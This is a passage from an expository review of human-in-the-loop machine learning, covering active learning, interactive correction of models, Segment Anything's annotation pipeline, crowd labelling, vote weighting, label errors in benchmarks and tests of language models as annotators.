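| Smaller model, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Larger model, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model, with 3.25 billion parameters, improved by 55–65% using roughly 400 training examples on the easier task and 250 on the harder one. The smaller model improved almost not at all, but it matched the old result with far fewer labels. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to bigger models in Google's production systems. In the experiments with published scores, the reduction was a few hundredfold.

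It is unclear how much of the improvement came from selection. The crowd workers' labels agreed only moderately with the experts' (0.59 and 0.41), while the experts agreed closely with each other (0.81 and 0.78). The share of rule-breaking advertisements also rose from about 5% to 40%. Krause and Chang did not train a model on a few hundred randomly selected advertisements with expert labels, which would have separated the effect of better labels from the effect of better selection. The test examples also came from the selection process, so they resembled the new training data more closely than the old. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred careful labels can replace a large set of careless ones, but weaker evidence for this way of choosing which examples to label.

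*RLTHF* (2025) divides the work in a similar way for judgements about which of two answers is better. A language model judges first. A second model, trained to score answers, then helps identify the judgements most likely to be wrong, and people correct those. The method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% as many human judgements.

In *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people write simple labelling rules for a collection of texts, and the system selects texts where the model is unsure or the rules conflict. A language model analyses these texts and suggests corrections, which a person accepts or changes. In tests against two established labelling tools and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system achieved similar or higher accuracy in much less labelling time. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether current models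 still need this help. Li and colleagues also mention automation bias as a risk of relying on a language model's labels. The risk may be greatest for the texts their system selects, because a person who finds a text hard has less reason to reject a confident suggestion.

Some recent work described as active learning uses the same cycle without a human annotator. In *Active Learning for Scalable Data Selection in Instruction Tuning*, a small model repeatedly selects training material for a larger one, which saves computing time rather than human labour.

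### The annotator's side

Traditional active learning assumes an annotator who is always available, always right, and equally quick with every question. Real annotators tire, and active learning may make this worse. A radiologist who labels random mammograms sees mostly easy ones, whereas uncertainty sampling leaves a long run of borderline scans. Andersen and Maalej say the work tends to be boring and tedious at scale, and that the model must retrain quickly so that the person doesn't have to wait between batches. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language technology, asks about finding good enough annotators and sharing work among them, as well as about the choice of algorithm.

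*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, proposes choosing who labels each example as well as which examples to label. For each example, the software ranks the available people by past accuracy on similar cases, current mood and fatigue. In simulations on five datasets, including breast cancer detection and handwritten digits, this produced fewer labelling errors than using past accuracy alone, though the final models improved less.

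The annotators in these simulations were computer programs, so Mortágua had to decide how strongly mood and fatigue would affect them. Fatigue set in after 50 labels and increased with every 20 more, and each level lowered performance by 2% in one set of runs and 4% in another. Each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale raised accuracy by 6%. To get that number, Mortágua cautiously halved the 12% effect of happiness on productivity that other researchers had found among sales staff and among students adding up numbers. The thesis therefore shows that scheduling by mood and fatigue would help if the effects were this large, but someone would still have to measure them in professional annotators.

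An employer adopting the scheme would need to record its annotators' moods during the day, and software would use the record to decide who gets which question. A less intrusive change is to let annotators answer "unsure". Mortágua cites several systems that do this and use the answers to learn which questions suit which person. Annotators can then turn down a question but still can't propose one, which Andersen and Maalej think wastes human experience when the annotator is an expert. A radiologist may know that the software keeps mistaking surgical clips for calcium deposits, but if it makes the mistake with high confidence, uncertainty sampling will never send her those scans.

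## Teaching a model by correcting it, from 2003

Interactive machine learning lets the radiologist correct mistakes that active learning misses because the software is confident in its wrong answers. She can look through the software's output, find a surgical clip marked as a calcium deposit, and correct it at once, though this only works for mistakes she notices.

### Painting on photographs

*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) presented Crayons, a program for designers who wanted to control a computer through a camera but knew nothing about image processing. To make a hand tracker, a designer loads some photographs and paints a few strokes in one colour over skin and in another over the background. Within one to three seconds, Crayons trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and shows how it classified each pixel as a transparent layer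 over the photograph. If part of the wall is classified as skin, the designer paints it with the background colour and retrains.

Crayons described each pixel with about 175 measurements of colour at and around it, and sorted pixels with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the redness exceeds some threshold. Finding the best threshold for every measurement took too long, so the program searched only the middle 20% of values. The resulting trees learned less from the same strokes, but Fails and Olsen expected quick corrections to make up for that.

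Fails and Olsen gave five briefly trained users four tasks and timed how long they took to build a classifier that agreed with careful hand labelling on 98% of pixels. On average, this took 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, 2 minutes 30 seconds for paper cards, about a minute for a robot car and 39 seconds for a laser spot. Programming such a classifier by hand could take weeks. Users who painted a little and then looked at the result finished sooner than those who painted a lot between rounds. But agreement was measured on the same photographs that the users had painted, so the times show how quickly people can fit a classifier to the images in front of them and give little evidence of how it would work in another room.

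A second Crayons experiment suggests that how well a method generalises matters as well as how fast it retrains. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) describes how ten users trained a skin classifier with two learning methods, one that retrained faster and one that generalised better from each stroke. Users needed three to four minutes with the method that generalised better and more than ten with the faster one. Crayons users also had to guess which pixels to paint and when to stop. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from the same university, tried to solve both problems with active learning and an estimate of accuracy.

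### What people offer besides labels

In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) collected evidence that people dislike being a source of answers and want to contribute more than labels. In one experiment, people taught a robot by example while the robot chose the questions. The constant questions annoyed them, and some lost track of what they were teaching. The robot learned just as fast if people decided when it could ask, and they preferred this.

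In another experiment, researchers showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier with explanations of its predictions, and invited any feedback that might fix its mistakes. They received about 500 suggestions. People proposed new features (properties of a message that the classifier could use), more weight for some words, and changes to how the classifier extracted information from the text. They could not have made these suggestions through an interface that accepts only labels.

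Users of an image classifier called CueFlik built better models in the same amount of time when they could undo labels and return to earlier versions. One user compared working without these features to typing without a backspace key. Another program, ManiMatrix, let users specify which errors mattered most. It displayed a table of a classifier's right and wrong answers, and users clicked on a type of error to make it rarer, which usually made another type more common. With a tool like this, a radiologist could decide how many false alarms to accept for each tumour found, which she cannot do by labelling scans.

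Training a model can also change the person who trains it. A cellist who trained a program to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Music students using the same program sometimes changed their goals to suit what it could learn. This does no harm in music, but a radiologist who gradually adjusted her idea of a suspicious shadow to match the software would put patients at risk.

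Richer controls can also confuse people. In a 2011 experiment that Amershi and colleagues describe, users could ask a text classifier why it had chosen a category and then adjust the weight of individual words. Most users made the classifier significantly more accurate, but all ran into difficulties. They had thousands of words to choose from, and changing the weight of one could alter the predictions for apparently unrelated messages.

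### The teacher as the scarce resource

In *Machine Teaching* (2017), Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft argued that researchers should try to make the teacher more productive, meaning anyone with knowledge to pass on, whether or not they understand the algorithm. Their reason was that unlabelled data and computing power had become plentiful, while few people could build a model and subject experts had little time. Most machine learning research instead tries to get more accuracy out of a fixed set of data.

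In Simard and colleagues' procedure, the teacher searches the unlabelled collection for examples the model gets wrong, labels one, and retrains the model. If the model still gets that example wrong, either the label is mistaken or the model lacks a feature that distinguishes the example from others. The teacher then corrects the label or adds a feature. For instance, a radiologist might train a small model to detect the metallic brightness of surgical clips and feed its output into the main model. The procedure also borrows habits from programming, such as keeping old versions and writing notes so that another teacher can take over.

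*Machine Teaching* presents an argument rather than an experiment, and part of it is out of date because neural networks now learn most of their features from data, so teachers seldom need to supply them by hand. The claim that expert time is scarce has held up better, and Krause and Chang's work on advertisements suggests how useful a few hundred expert labels can be. But the teaching procedure also takes expert time, because the teacher has to work out why the model is wrong.

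### Corrections with reasons

A corrected label doesn't include the reason for the correction. If the radiologist changes "calcium deposit" to "surgical clip", the new label doesn't show whether she relied on the object's shape, brightness or position. In explanatory debugging, the system shows the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects the reasons as well as the answer.

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) gave 77 people half an hour to train a program to sort messages about hockey and baseball into two folders. One group could teach it only by filing messages. The other group also saw which words had led to each prediction, and could add words, remove them or change their weight.

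People who saw the explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked (15.8 points against 10.4). They filed fewer messages, 47 on average against 182, yet ended up with better classifiers. Their average F1 score was 0.85, against 0.77 for people who saw no explanations. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses messages or files the wrong ones. Their corrections also improved the classifiers up to twice as much per action.

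The task suited the method because most people can name words that distinguish hockey from baseball, and the classifier gave each word its own weight, which users could adjust directly. A neural network that analyses mammograms does not have a separate weight for each feature a person could name. Explanatory interactive learning, a term introduced by Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting in 2019, extends the idea to such models. The system might highlight the parts of a scan that most affected its prediction, and a radiologist would then mark any that should not have mattered, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner.

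One way to train on these marks comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Training minimises a number called the loss, which normally measures only how wrong the answers are. Their version adds a penalty for using the wrong evidence:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ [Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ]²

The first part is the ordinary loss. For scan n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the probability the model gives to k. The loss is high when the correct answer gets a low probability. In the second part, Aₙᵢ is 1 if the radiologist marked pixel i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities change when the brightness of that pixel, xₙᵢ, changes slightly. An unmarked pixel adds nothing. A marked pixel with a derivative of 3 adds 9λ, and one with a derivative of 1 adds λ, so training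 pushes the model to ignore the marked pixels. λ sets how much the reasons count compared with the answers. The full formula also has a standard term that keeps the parameters small.

Ross and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network relied on the squares and got about 55% of the test digits right. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought accuracy back almost to its level on unaltered digits. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) dealt with a similar problem in images of sugar beet leaves, where a network had learned to detect disease partly from the background.

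The penalty works only for evidence that a person can see and mark. A person can easily circle a stamp in the corner, but not a slight difference in contrast between two scanners, which affects the whole image. The penalty also discourages the model from using the marked evidence without identifying what it should use instead.

In theory, explaining a correction can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, analyse a learner that justifies each prediction with an earlier example. For instance, it might label an animal a zebra because the animal resembles a zebra it has already seen. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and a feature that separates the two animals, such as the new animal's lack of stripes. They construct a problem in which a learner that receives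 only labels may keep making mistakes for ever, while one that also receives features makes at most one.

They also analyse a less artificial problem, in which each of R groups of examples is defined by a combination of up to M features. The best learner makes at most R × M mistakes. A radiologist teaching the software to recognise four harmless findings, each defined by up to three features, would have to correct it at most 12 times. This assumes her explanations are always right. If she sometimes gives a wrong reason, no method can guarantee for every such problem that the resulting extra mistakes will become a negligible share of predictions.

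Some systems let users give reasons for their corrections but make little use of them. In *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025), users correct a model that divides street scenes into categories such as sky, trees and buildings, and can indicate why it failed, for example because it treats everything blue as sky. The system then applies each correction to similar regions in other images. Shaeri and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 9 percentage points with a third to a quarter of the annotation effort of ordinary retraining. But their loss function contains only the corrected labels, so the model never receives the reasons directly. The system also finds similar regions partly by colour and texture, the superficial cues that the corrections are meant to overcome, so a careless correction could spread to many images.

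### Segment Anything

Meta used the same cycle of proposal and correction to outline a vast number of objects. Its Segment Anything model takes an image and a hint, such as a click on a dog, and returns a mask, the set of pixels the dog covers. Sporring points out that further clicks can improve the mask without changing the model. The model learns from people's corrections only when Meta retrains it on the finished masks.

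Kirillov and colleagues describe three stages of collecting masks in *Segment Anything* (2023). In the first, annotators clicked on objects, the model proposed masks, and the annotators fixed them with a digital brush and eraser. Meta retrained the model six times during this stage, and the average time per mask fell by more than half. In the second, the model masked the objects it detected with high confidence, and annotators added the ones it had missed, which were harder and took longer. In the third, the model generated masks without annotators. A grid of 32 by 32 points replaced the clicks, and filters removed doubtful and duplicate masks.

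*SAM 2* (Ravi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to video. Annotators first outlined each object frame by frame with the help of the 2023 model. Later, a new model carried the outline from one frame to the next, and annotators only had to correct it where it drifted.

| Stage | What annotators did | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | Clicked on objects and fixed proposed masks | 4.3 million masks | 34 seconds per mask, falling to 14 |
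| 2023, second | Added objects the model had missed | 5.9 million masks | 34 seconds per mask |
| 2023, third | Nothing | 1.1 billion masks | None |
| 2024, first | Outlined objects in every video frame | 16,000 tracked objects | 37.8 seconds per frame |
| 2024, second | Corrected outlines carried between frames | 63,500 tracked objects | 7.4 seconds per frame |
| 2024, third | Corrected the full video model with occasional clicks | 197,000 tracked objects | 4.5 seconds per frame |

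The November 2025 version, *SAM 3* (Carion and colleagues), finds every object that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat", so it can draw a poor mask or miss an object altogether. For each image and phrase, the model proposes masks, and a verifier checks first whether they are good enough and then whether any object is missing. Annotators redraw masks only where a check fails.

At first people did all the checking and produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. Meta then trained language models on their decisions and used these models for most of the checking. This roughly doubled the pipeline's output, and the second phase added 122 million pairs. A third phase added 19.5 million, many from specialised fields, and a fourth moved on to video. Meta reported that the combined system was about five times faster than people alone when the object in the phrase was absent from the image, but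 only 36% faster when it was present. The gain was smaller in the second case because outlining overlapping objects is harder to automate than confirming that an object is absent.

To check the quality of the automatic masks, Kirillov and colleagues also asked professional annotators to improve about 50,000 of them. In 94% of cases, the original and improved masks overlapped by more than 90%. This is good evidence that the masks contain few obvious errors. But the annotators started from the model's masks, so they may have accepted plausible outlines where they would have drawn different ones from scratch. *SAM 3*'s verifiers could have the same bias towards plausible outlines, since they learned from what people accepted.

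### How much time correction saves

Small laboratories use the same cycle, but Sporring's review gives reasons to be careful with their figures. One physician corrected a model's outlines of 933 hearts while the model kept learning. The last ten took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds for outlining a heart by hand. That comparison leaves out the earlier hearts, which the model outlined less well. In a fairer test of a related program, two annotators spent equal time either correcting a model or labelling images densely. The models trained on corrections performed slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

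Better outlines during annotation may not lead to a better model. Five annotators outlined clusters of cells with two programs, each taking 0.7 seconds per object. The program that gave the better outlines during annotation (0.76 against 0.72 on a common accuracy measure) did worse on new images afterwards (0.42 against 0.51). Many other studies replace the annotator with simulated clicks. A simulation built from 475,544 real clicks needed 5–29% more clicks than the usual simulation to reach the same accuracy, so studies with idealised clicks probably overstate how much effort annotators save.

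*Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) records a whole project from the start. Pizzorno, a Harvard historian, needed a parser (a program that identifies each word's grammatical role) for household inventories compiled in Marseille between 1258 and 1446. Existing Latin parsers did badly on them, partly because the clerks mixed Latin with Occitan and often left out verbs. In each of nine rounds, a parser analysed about 200 randomly selected sentences, Pizzorno corrected its analyses, and a new parser was trained on all the corrections so far.

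After 33 hours and 1,804 sentences, the share of words that the parser linked to the right word with the right relation had risen from 0.48 to 0.92. The time per sentence fell from about two and a half minutes in the first round to about half a minute in the last. Two of the largest jumps in accuracy came when Pizzorno also rebuilt the parser's numerical descriptions of words, so the corrections may not account for all of the improvement.

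Pizzorno suggests that a project could stop when the share of words the annotator changes levels off, which can be measured without a test set. Here that share fell from 54% to a plateau of 14–18% after the fourth round. Stopping then would have been much too early, because the parser scored only 0.70 and reached 0.92 after five more rounds.

Another weakness is that Pizzorno also produced the test sentences by correcting a parser's output, and nobody else checked them. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak and colleagues, 2016) found that people who edit a parser's analysis are biased towards it. Their annotations were worse than those made without the parser's suggestions, and tests based on them overestimated the parser's accuracy. Pizzorno's parser has certainly improved a great deal, but its true score may be somewhat lower than 0.92. A project can guard against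 this bias by having someone label a small test set without seeing a model's suggestions.

Proposals can still help annotators. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies in which people labelled most accurately when they saw the model's prediction along with enough context, but not the model's uncertainty. The context may allow people to reject a bad suggestion.

### Correcting a prompt

Since people began directing language models with written instructions, or prompts, they have often corrected the prompt instead of retraining the model. An edit takes seconds, but fixing one case can easily break another. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who mostly edited a prompt, tried a few inputs, and judged the results by intuition. One team could manage a proper human review only about once a month. Prompts developed this way can end up fitted to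 the few cases someone happened to try.

In Lee and Kahng's system, the test set grows along with the prompt. The system generates difficult inputs, and the user marks each of the model's responses as right or wrong. When a response is wrong, the user gives a reason or picks a suggested one. The system then generates three similar inputs to test whether the reason holds beyond the first case. It proposes a change to the prompt and runs the old and new prompts on every example collected so far, so a change that breaks an earlier case shows up immediately.

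Sixteen university students used this system and a plain prompt editor for up to ten minutes each to write rules for moderating comments. Their test sets averaged 14.2 examples with the system and 7.9 with the editor. Of these examples, 52% exposed a failure with the system, compared with 27% with the editor. The students then labelled 20 real comments according to the policy they had in mind. The model's decisions matched these labels better with prompts from the system (average F1 score 0.69) than with prompts from the editor (0.56).

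The plain editor lacked several features at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. In a separate simulation, removing the reasons and the similar inputs cut most of the gain from the first revision, which suggests that they matter. The students also labelled the 20 comments after using each tool, and the system's examples and suggested reasons may have changed what they wanted. Some of the better match could therefore come from the students' labels shifting towards the model's.

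People also change their minds without such help. In a 2014 study, Kulesza and others asked people to sort the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. Often their idea of the category had developed as they saw more examples. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, warn that users tend to blame the system for a poor model when their own inconsistent training is at fault. They also warn against reading too much into what users do. For example, a tool for grouping contacts took a skipped name as evidence that the person did not belong in the group, although the user might have overlooked it.

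A stored test set makes such inconsistencies easier to find because it keeps old and new decisions together. But it also keeps labels that the user no longer agrees with, and a revised prompt will score lower for disagreeing with them, so someone has to review the old labels whenever the policy changes. This was simple in Lee and Kahng's study because the student who labelled the comments also set the policy. By contrast, Segment Anything's annotators could reject a mask, but Meta decided what counted as a good one.

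## Getting reliable labels from people and models, from 2008

A student who writes her own moderation rules can label 20 comments in a few minutes, but a program that recognises thousands of kinds of object needs millions of labels, more than one person can supply. From 2005, researchers could buy labels through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. The workers were anonymous, usually untrained in the task, and free to answer as many or as few questions as they liked. Researchers therefore had to find out how far they could trust the answers, and had to do so again when language models began to supply labels.

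### Labels from online crowds

For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) bought ten labels for each item in five language tasks that experts had already labelled. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82, or about 0.12 cents each.

Individual workers did worse than experts. In one task, people rated how much anger, fear, joy and other emotions a headline conveyed. A single expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' at 0.58 on average, and a single worker's at 0.43. Averaging the ratings of four workers was usually enough to match an expert. Sadness took only two workers and surprise took nine, while even ten were not enough for fear.

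In another task, workers read 177 sentences containing the word "president" and chose between the head of a company, the head of a foreign country and the President of the United States. The workers' most common answer for each sentence matched the expert label in all but one case. In that case, an expert had mistakenly labelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose a different answer.

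Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) used the same website to build *ImageNet*, a far larger collection. They took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". For each category, they queried several image search engines in English and four other languages and gathered an average of more than 10,000 candidate images. Only about one in ten search results showed the intended object, so workers received a definition and a set of images and marked the images that contained the object.

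Some categories needed more votes than others. Deng and colleagues first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images from each category, and used these votes to estimate how much confidence fewer votes would justify. They then collected votes on each remaining image until the confidence passed a set threshold.

| Votes on an image | Chance that a "cat" image is correct | Chance that a "Burmese cat" image is correct |
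|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

The first version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and it later grew to about 14 million images. A separate group of people checked a sample of categories and judged 99.7% of the images correct. They checked only whether each image contained the object named in its label, so a photograph of a cat on a sofa would count as correct whether it was labelled "cat" or "sofa".

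### What a vote can correct

Suppose the hospital asks three annotators whether a scan shows a tumour. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one annotator's error makes the others no more likely to err. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. For any odd number n of annotators who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

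P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators are right. Five annotators at 80% give 94.2%. Voting makes matters worse if annotators are usually wrong: three who are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 35% of the time.

Shared mistakes limit how much voting can improve accuracy. Suppose that on one scan in ten, a surgical clip looks so much like a calcium deposit that every annotator gets it wrong. On the other scans, each annotator is right 88.9% of the time, independently of the others, so each still has an overall accuracy of 80%. The majority is then correct 86.9% of the time with three votes and 89.0% with five. More votes cannot raise the figure above 90%, because every annotator mislabels the scans with clips.

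*Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022), a survey of work on crowd labelling, lists several reasons why workers' errors may follow a pattern. For instance, workers' answers drift towards what they saw in the previous question, and their personal beliefs affect how they judge facts. Some of these patterns are easy to break up. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) recommends showing each annotator the items in a different random order. The order still affects everyone, but it no longer pushes them all the same way on the same item. A vote can then cancel much of the effect, though random order does not help with the surgical clips.

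### Weighing the votes

A simple majority gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. If the hospital knows how accurate its annotators are, it can weight each vote by the annotator's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

weight = ln[p / (1 − p)]

An annotator who is right 95% of the time has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. One who is right 70% of the time has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the first says "tumour" and two of the second kind say "no tumour", the first outvotes them by 2.94 to 1.69. When tumours and healthy scans are equally common and mistakes are independent, the first annotator is right in about 78% of such disputes. It takes four annotators at 70% to outvote one at 95%. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their answers count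 in reverse. Kashima and colleagues describe workers of this last kind, who ticked "junk mail" because they had misread an instruction to tick normal mail.

The full calculation also includes how common each answer is. If only 1% of scans show a tumour, a "tumour" label from the 95% annotator is right just 16% of the time, because her false alarms on healthy scans outnumber the tumours she finds.

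A project can measure workers' accuracy by mixing in questions with known answers. Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's error rates from a small set of expert labels and weighted the votes accordingly. The weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two events came first.

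Often the true answers are unknown. Doctors had this problem long before online crowds existed, because several of them may record different findings for a patient whose true condition nobody knows. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. The method estimates the true answers from the current error rates, then the error rates from those answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

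Suppose radiologists A, B and C label 100 scans, about half of which show tumours. The method can start from the majority vote, and first estimates each radiologist's accuracy by how often they agree with it, which is 95% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. B and C outvoted A on five scans. The method then weights each vote by the radiologist's estimated accuracy, giving A 2.94, B 1.39 and C 0.41, so A now wins those five disputes, with a 76% chance of being right. Next, it recalculates everyone's accuracy, weighting each possible answer by its probability. A stays at 95%, B falls to 78% and C falls to 54%, barely better than a coin toss, so C has even less influence on the next round.

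The full method keeps separate error rates for each true answer. A radiologist might miss 20% of tumours but raise a false alarm on only 2% of healthy scans. Her "tumour" label is then strong evidence for a tumour (ln(0.80/0.02) = 3.69), while her "no tumour" label is weaker evidence against one (ln(0.20/0.98) = −1.59).

The method assumes that the radiologists make their mistakes independently. If B and C trained together and learned the same wrong habit, their agreement can raise their estimated accuracy and lower A's, even when A is right. The basic version also ignores how difficult each scan is, so a radiologist who gets the hard cases will look worse than a colleague who gets the easy ones. Kashima and colleagues describe later versions that allow for difficulty, groups of similar workers and correlated errors, though even these cannot detect a mistake that everybody makes.

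### Mistakes in the answer key

Errors in training labels may do little harm if enough labels are correct, but errors in a test set are a bigger problem because people use the test to decide which model is best. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They had a model predict each example's label without having trained on that label, and flagged the examples where it gave another label a much higher probability than the official one. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they judged only a sample.

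On average, the workers confirmed about half of the flagged examples as errors. This came to at least 3.3% of labels across the ten collections, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings. The true figures may be higher because nobody checked the examples that the model had not flagged.

In the ImageNet images that researchers commonly use for testing, 2,916 of the 50,000 labels, or about 6%, were counted as errors. Not all of these were plainly wrong. For 1,428 images, most workers preferred the model's suggested label. For 597, they thought both labels applied, as with an image containing both a cat and a sofa. For 293, they thought neither did, and for the remaining 598 they could not agree.

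Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of models unchanged. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the larger models had learned regular mistakes in the labelling. If annotators mistake clips for calcium in both the training set and the test set, a model that reproduces the mistake scores higher than one that identifies the clips correctly. They estimated that a small image model would have overtaken a larger one if mislabelled images had been only 6% more prevalent.

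Researchers have since found that labels can also change when nobody has made an obvious mistake. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged tweets through five versions of the same labelling screen. Depending on the version, they marked between 52% and 59% of tweets as offensive and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. Models trained on the different sets of labels differed in accuracy by two or three percentage points, and a team using only one screen would not see any of these differences.

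### When annotators disagree for good reason

Voting, Dawid and Skene's method and the search for errors all assume that each item has one true label. That is reasonable for a tumour, because a biopsy can usually show the correct label, but less reasonable for judging whether a speech is emotional or a joke is offensive.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how much careful readers disagree. The three of them, all doctoral students at Harvard, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies and separately labelled 100 texts for each, following written rules and without discussing difficult cases. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

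α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The adjustment for chance matters when one answer is rare. On texts about commercial issues, pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37, because the answer was nearly always "no" and they would often have agreed by chance. Across the 14 studies, alpha ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning.

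Vague rules caused some of the disagreement. Alpha was only about 0.27 on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, so Nakamura, Tan and Yean wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. When they labelled the texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Writing the rules may itself have brought their views closer together. But most of the recent language models, which received only the written rules, also agreed with the researchers' labels more often than before, so the clearer rules probably account for much of the rise.

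Clearer rules cannot settle disagreements that come from annotators' differing values. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a mostly straight group of annotators rates as harmless. A majority vote makes that rating the final label. Dawid and Skene's method also estimates a high error rate for the gay annotators who objected, which reduces their influence on every other tweet. A project can avoid this by keeping all the labels and reporting the disagreement, or by training a model to predict it. However, most projects collect only about three labels per item, which is too few to represent a population.

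The people who commission labels normally decide whose judgement the labels should reflect, a choice no formula can make. Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators flag unclear instructions early and that projects revise the instructions as they go. This gives annotators some influence over what a label means, which they lack when their disagreement only lowers a score.

### Language models as annotators

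In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues reported that early language models matched reference labels made by people more often than crowd workers did. In later comparisons, some researchers found that models judged the topic of a text better than people did, while others found that models struggled with the specialised definitions political scientists use.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that comparisons between models' labels and people's labels are hard to interpret. When a model's label differs from a person's, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. An agreement score of 80% therefore means little unless we know how often a second person would have agreed with the first.

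The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, includes that comparison. It leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person did. Because the model's labels are much cheaper, it may do slightly worse, by a margin that researchers choose beforehand. But the same people must label every item in the test, and crowd workers often label only some of them. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version without this requirement. Of the 20 datasets it uses, 11 would not have qualified for the earlier test.

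Their test draws a random sample of items, with some items appearing more than once, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates the agreement among these labels, R_h. Then it replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates the agreement again, R_m. After repeating this a few hundred times, it passes the model if the following holds in at least 95% of the samples:

R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > 0

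The last term is the margin, 10% of the disagreement among the people. If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56.

The formula also shows why the test needs people who agree with one another. If human agreement is only 0.05, the margin is 0.095, so a model that answers at random can pass, because even losing all of that agreement would fall within the margin. In simulations, random answers began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their datasets in which people choose the better of two outputs.

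The 18 models tested included some from 2026. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure is somewhat generous, since several attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every text model passed on the CEBaB reviews dataset, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, people agreed very closely (0.90), and no mixed panel got above 0.61.

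One dataset, of small photographs, had independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is encouraging, but recognising objects in photographs is very different from judging whether an argument is persuasive.

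Like majority voting, the test can favour the larger group of annotators. In simulations where a large and a small group held different views, a model that copied the large group usually passed and one that copied the small group rarely did. Omar and colleagues therefore offer two variants. One runs the test separately within each group. The other also fails a model that makes the labels more uniform than people's labels are, because this would hide real disagreement.

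About 100 items were often enough to reach a conclusion. With three labels per scan, a hospital would need 300 labels from its radiologists to find out whether a model could help with the other 100,000 scans.

### Easy and hard tasks

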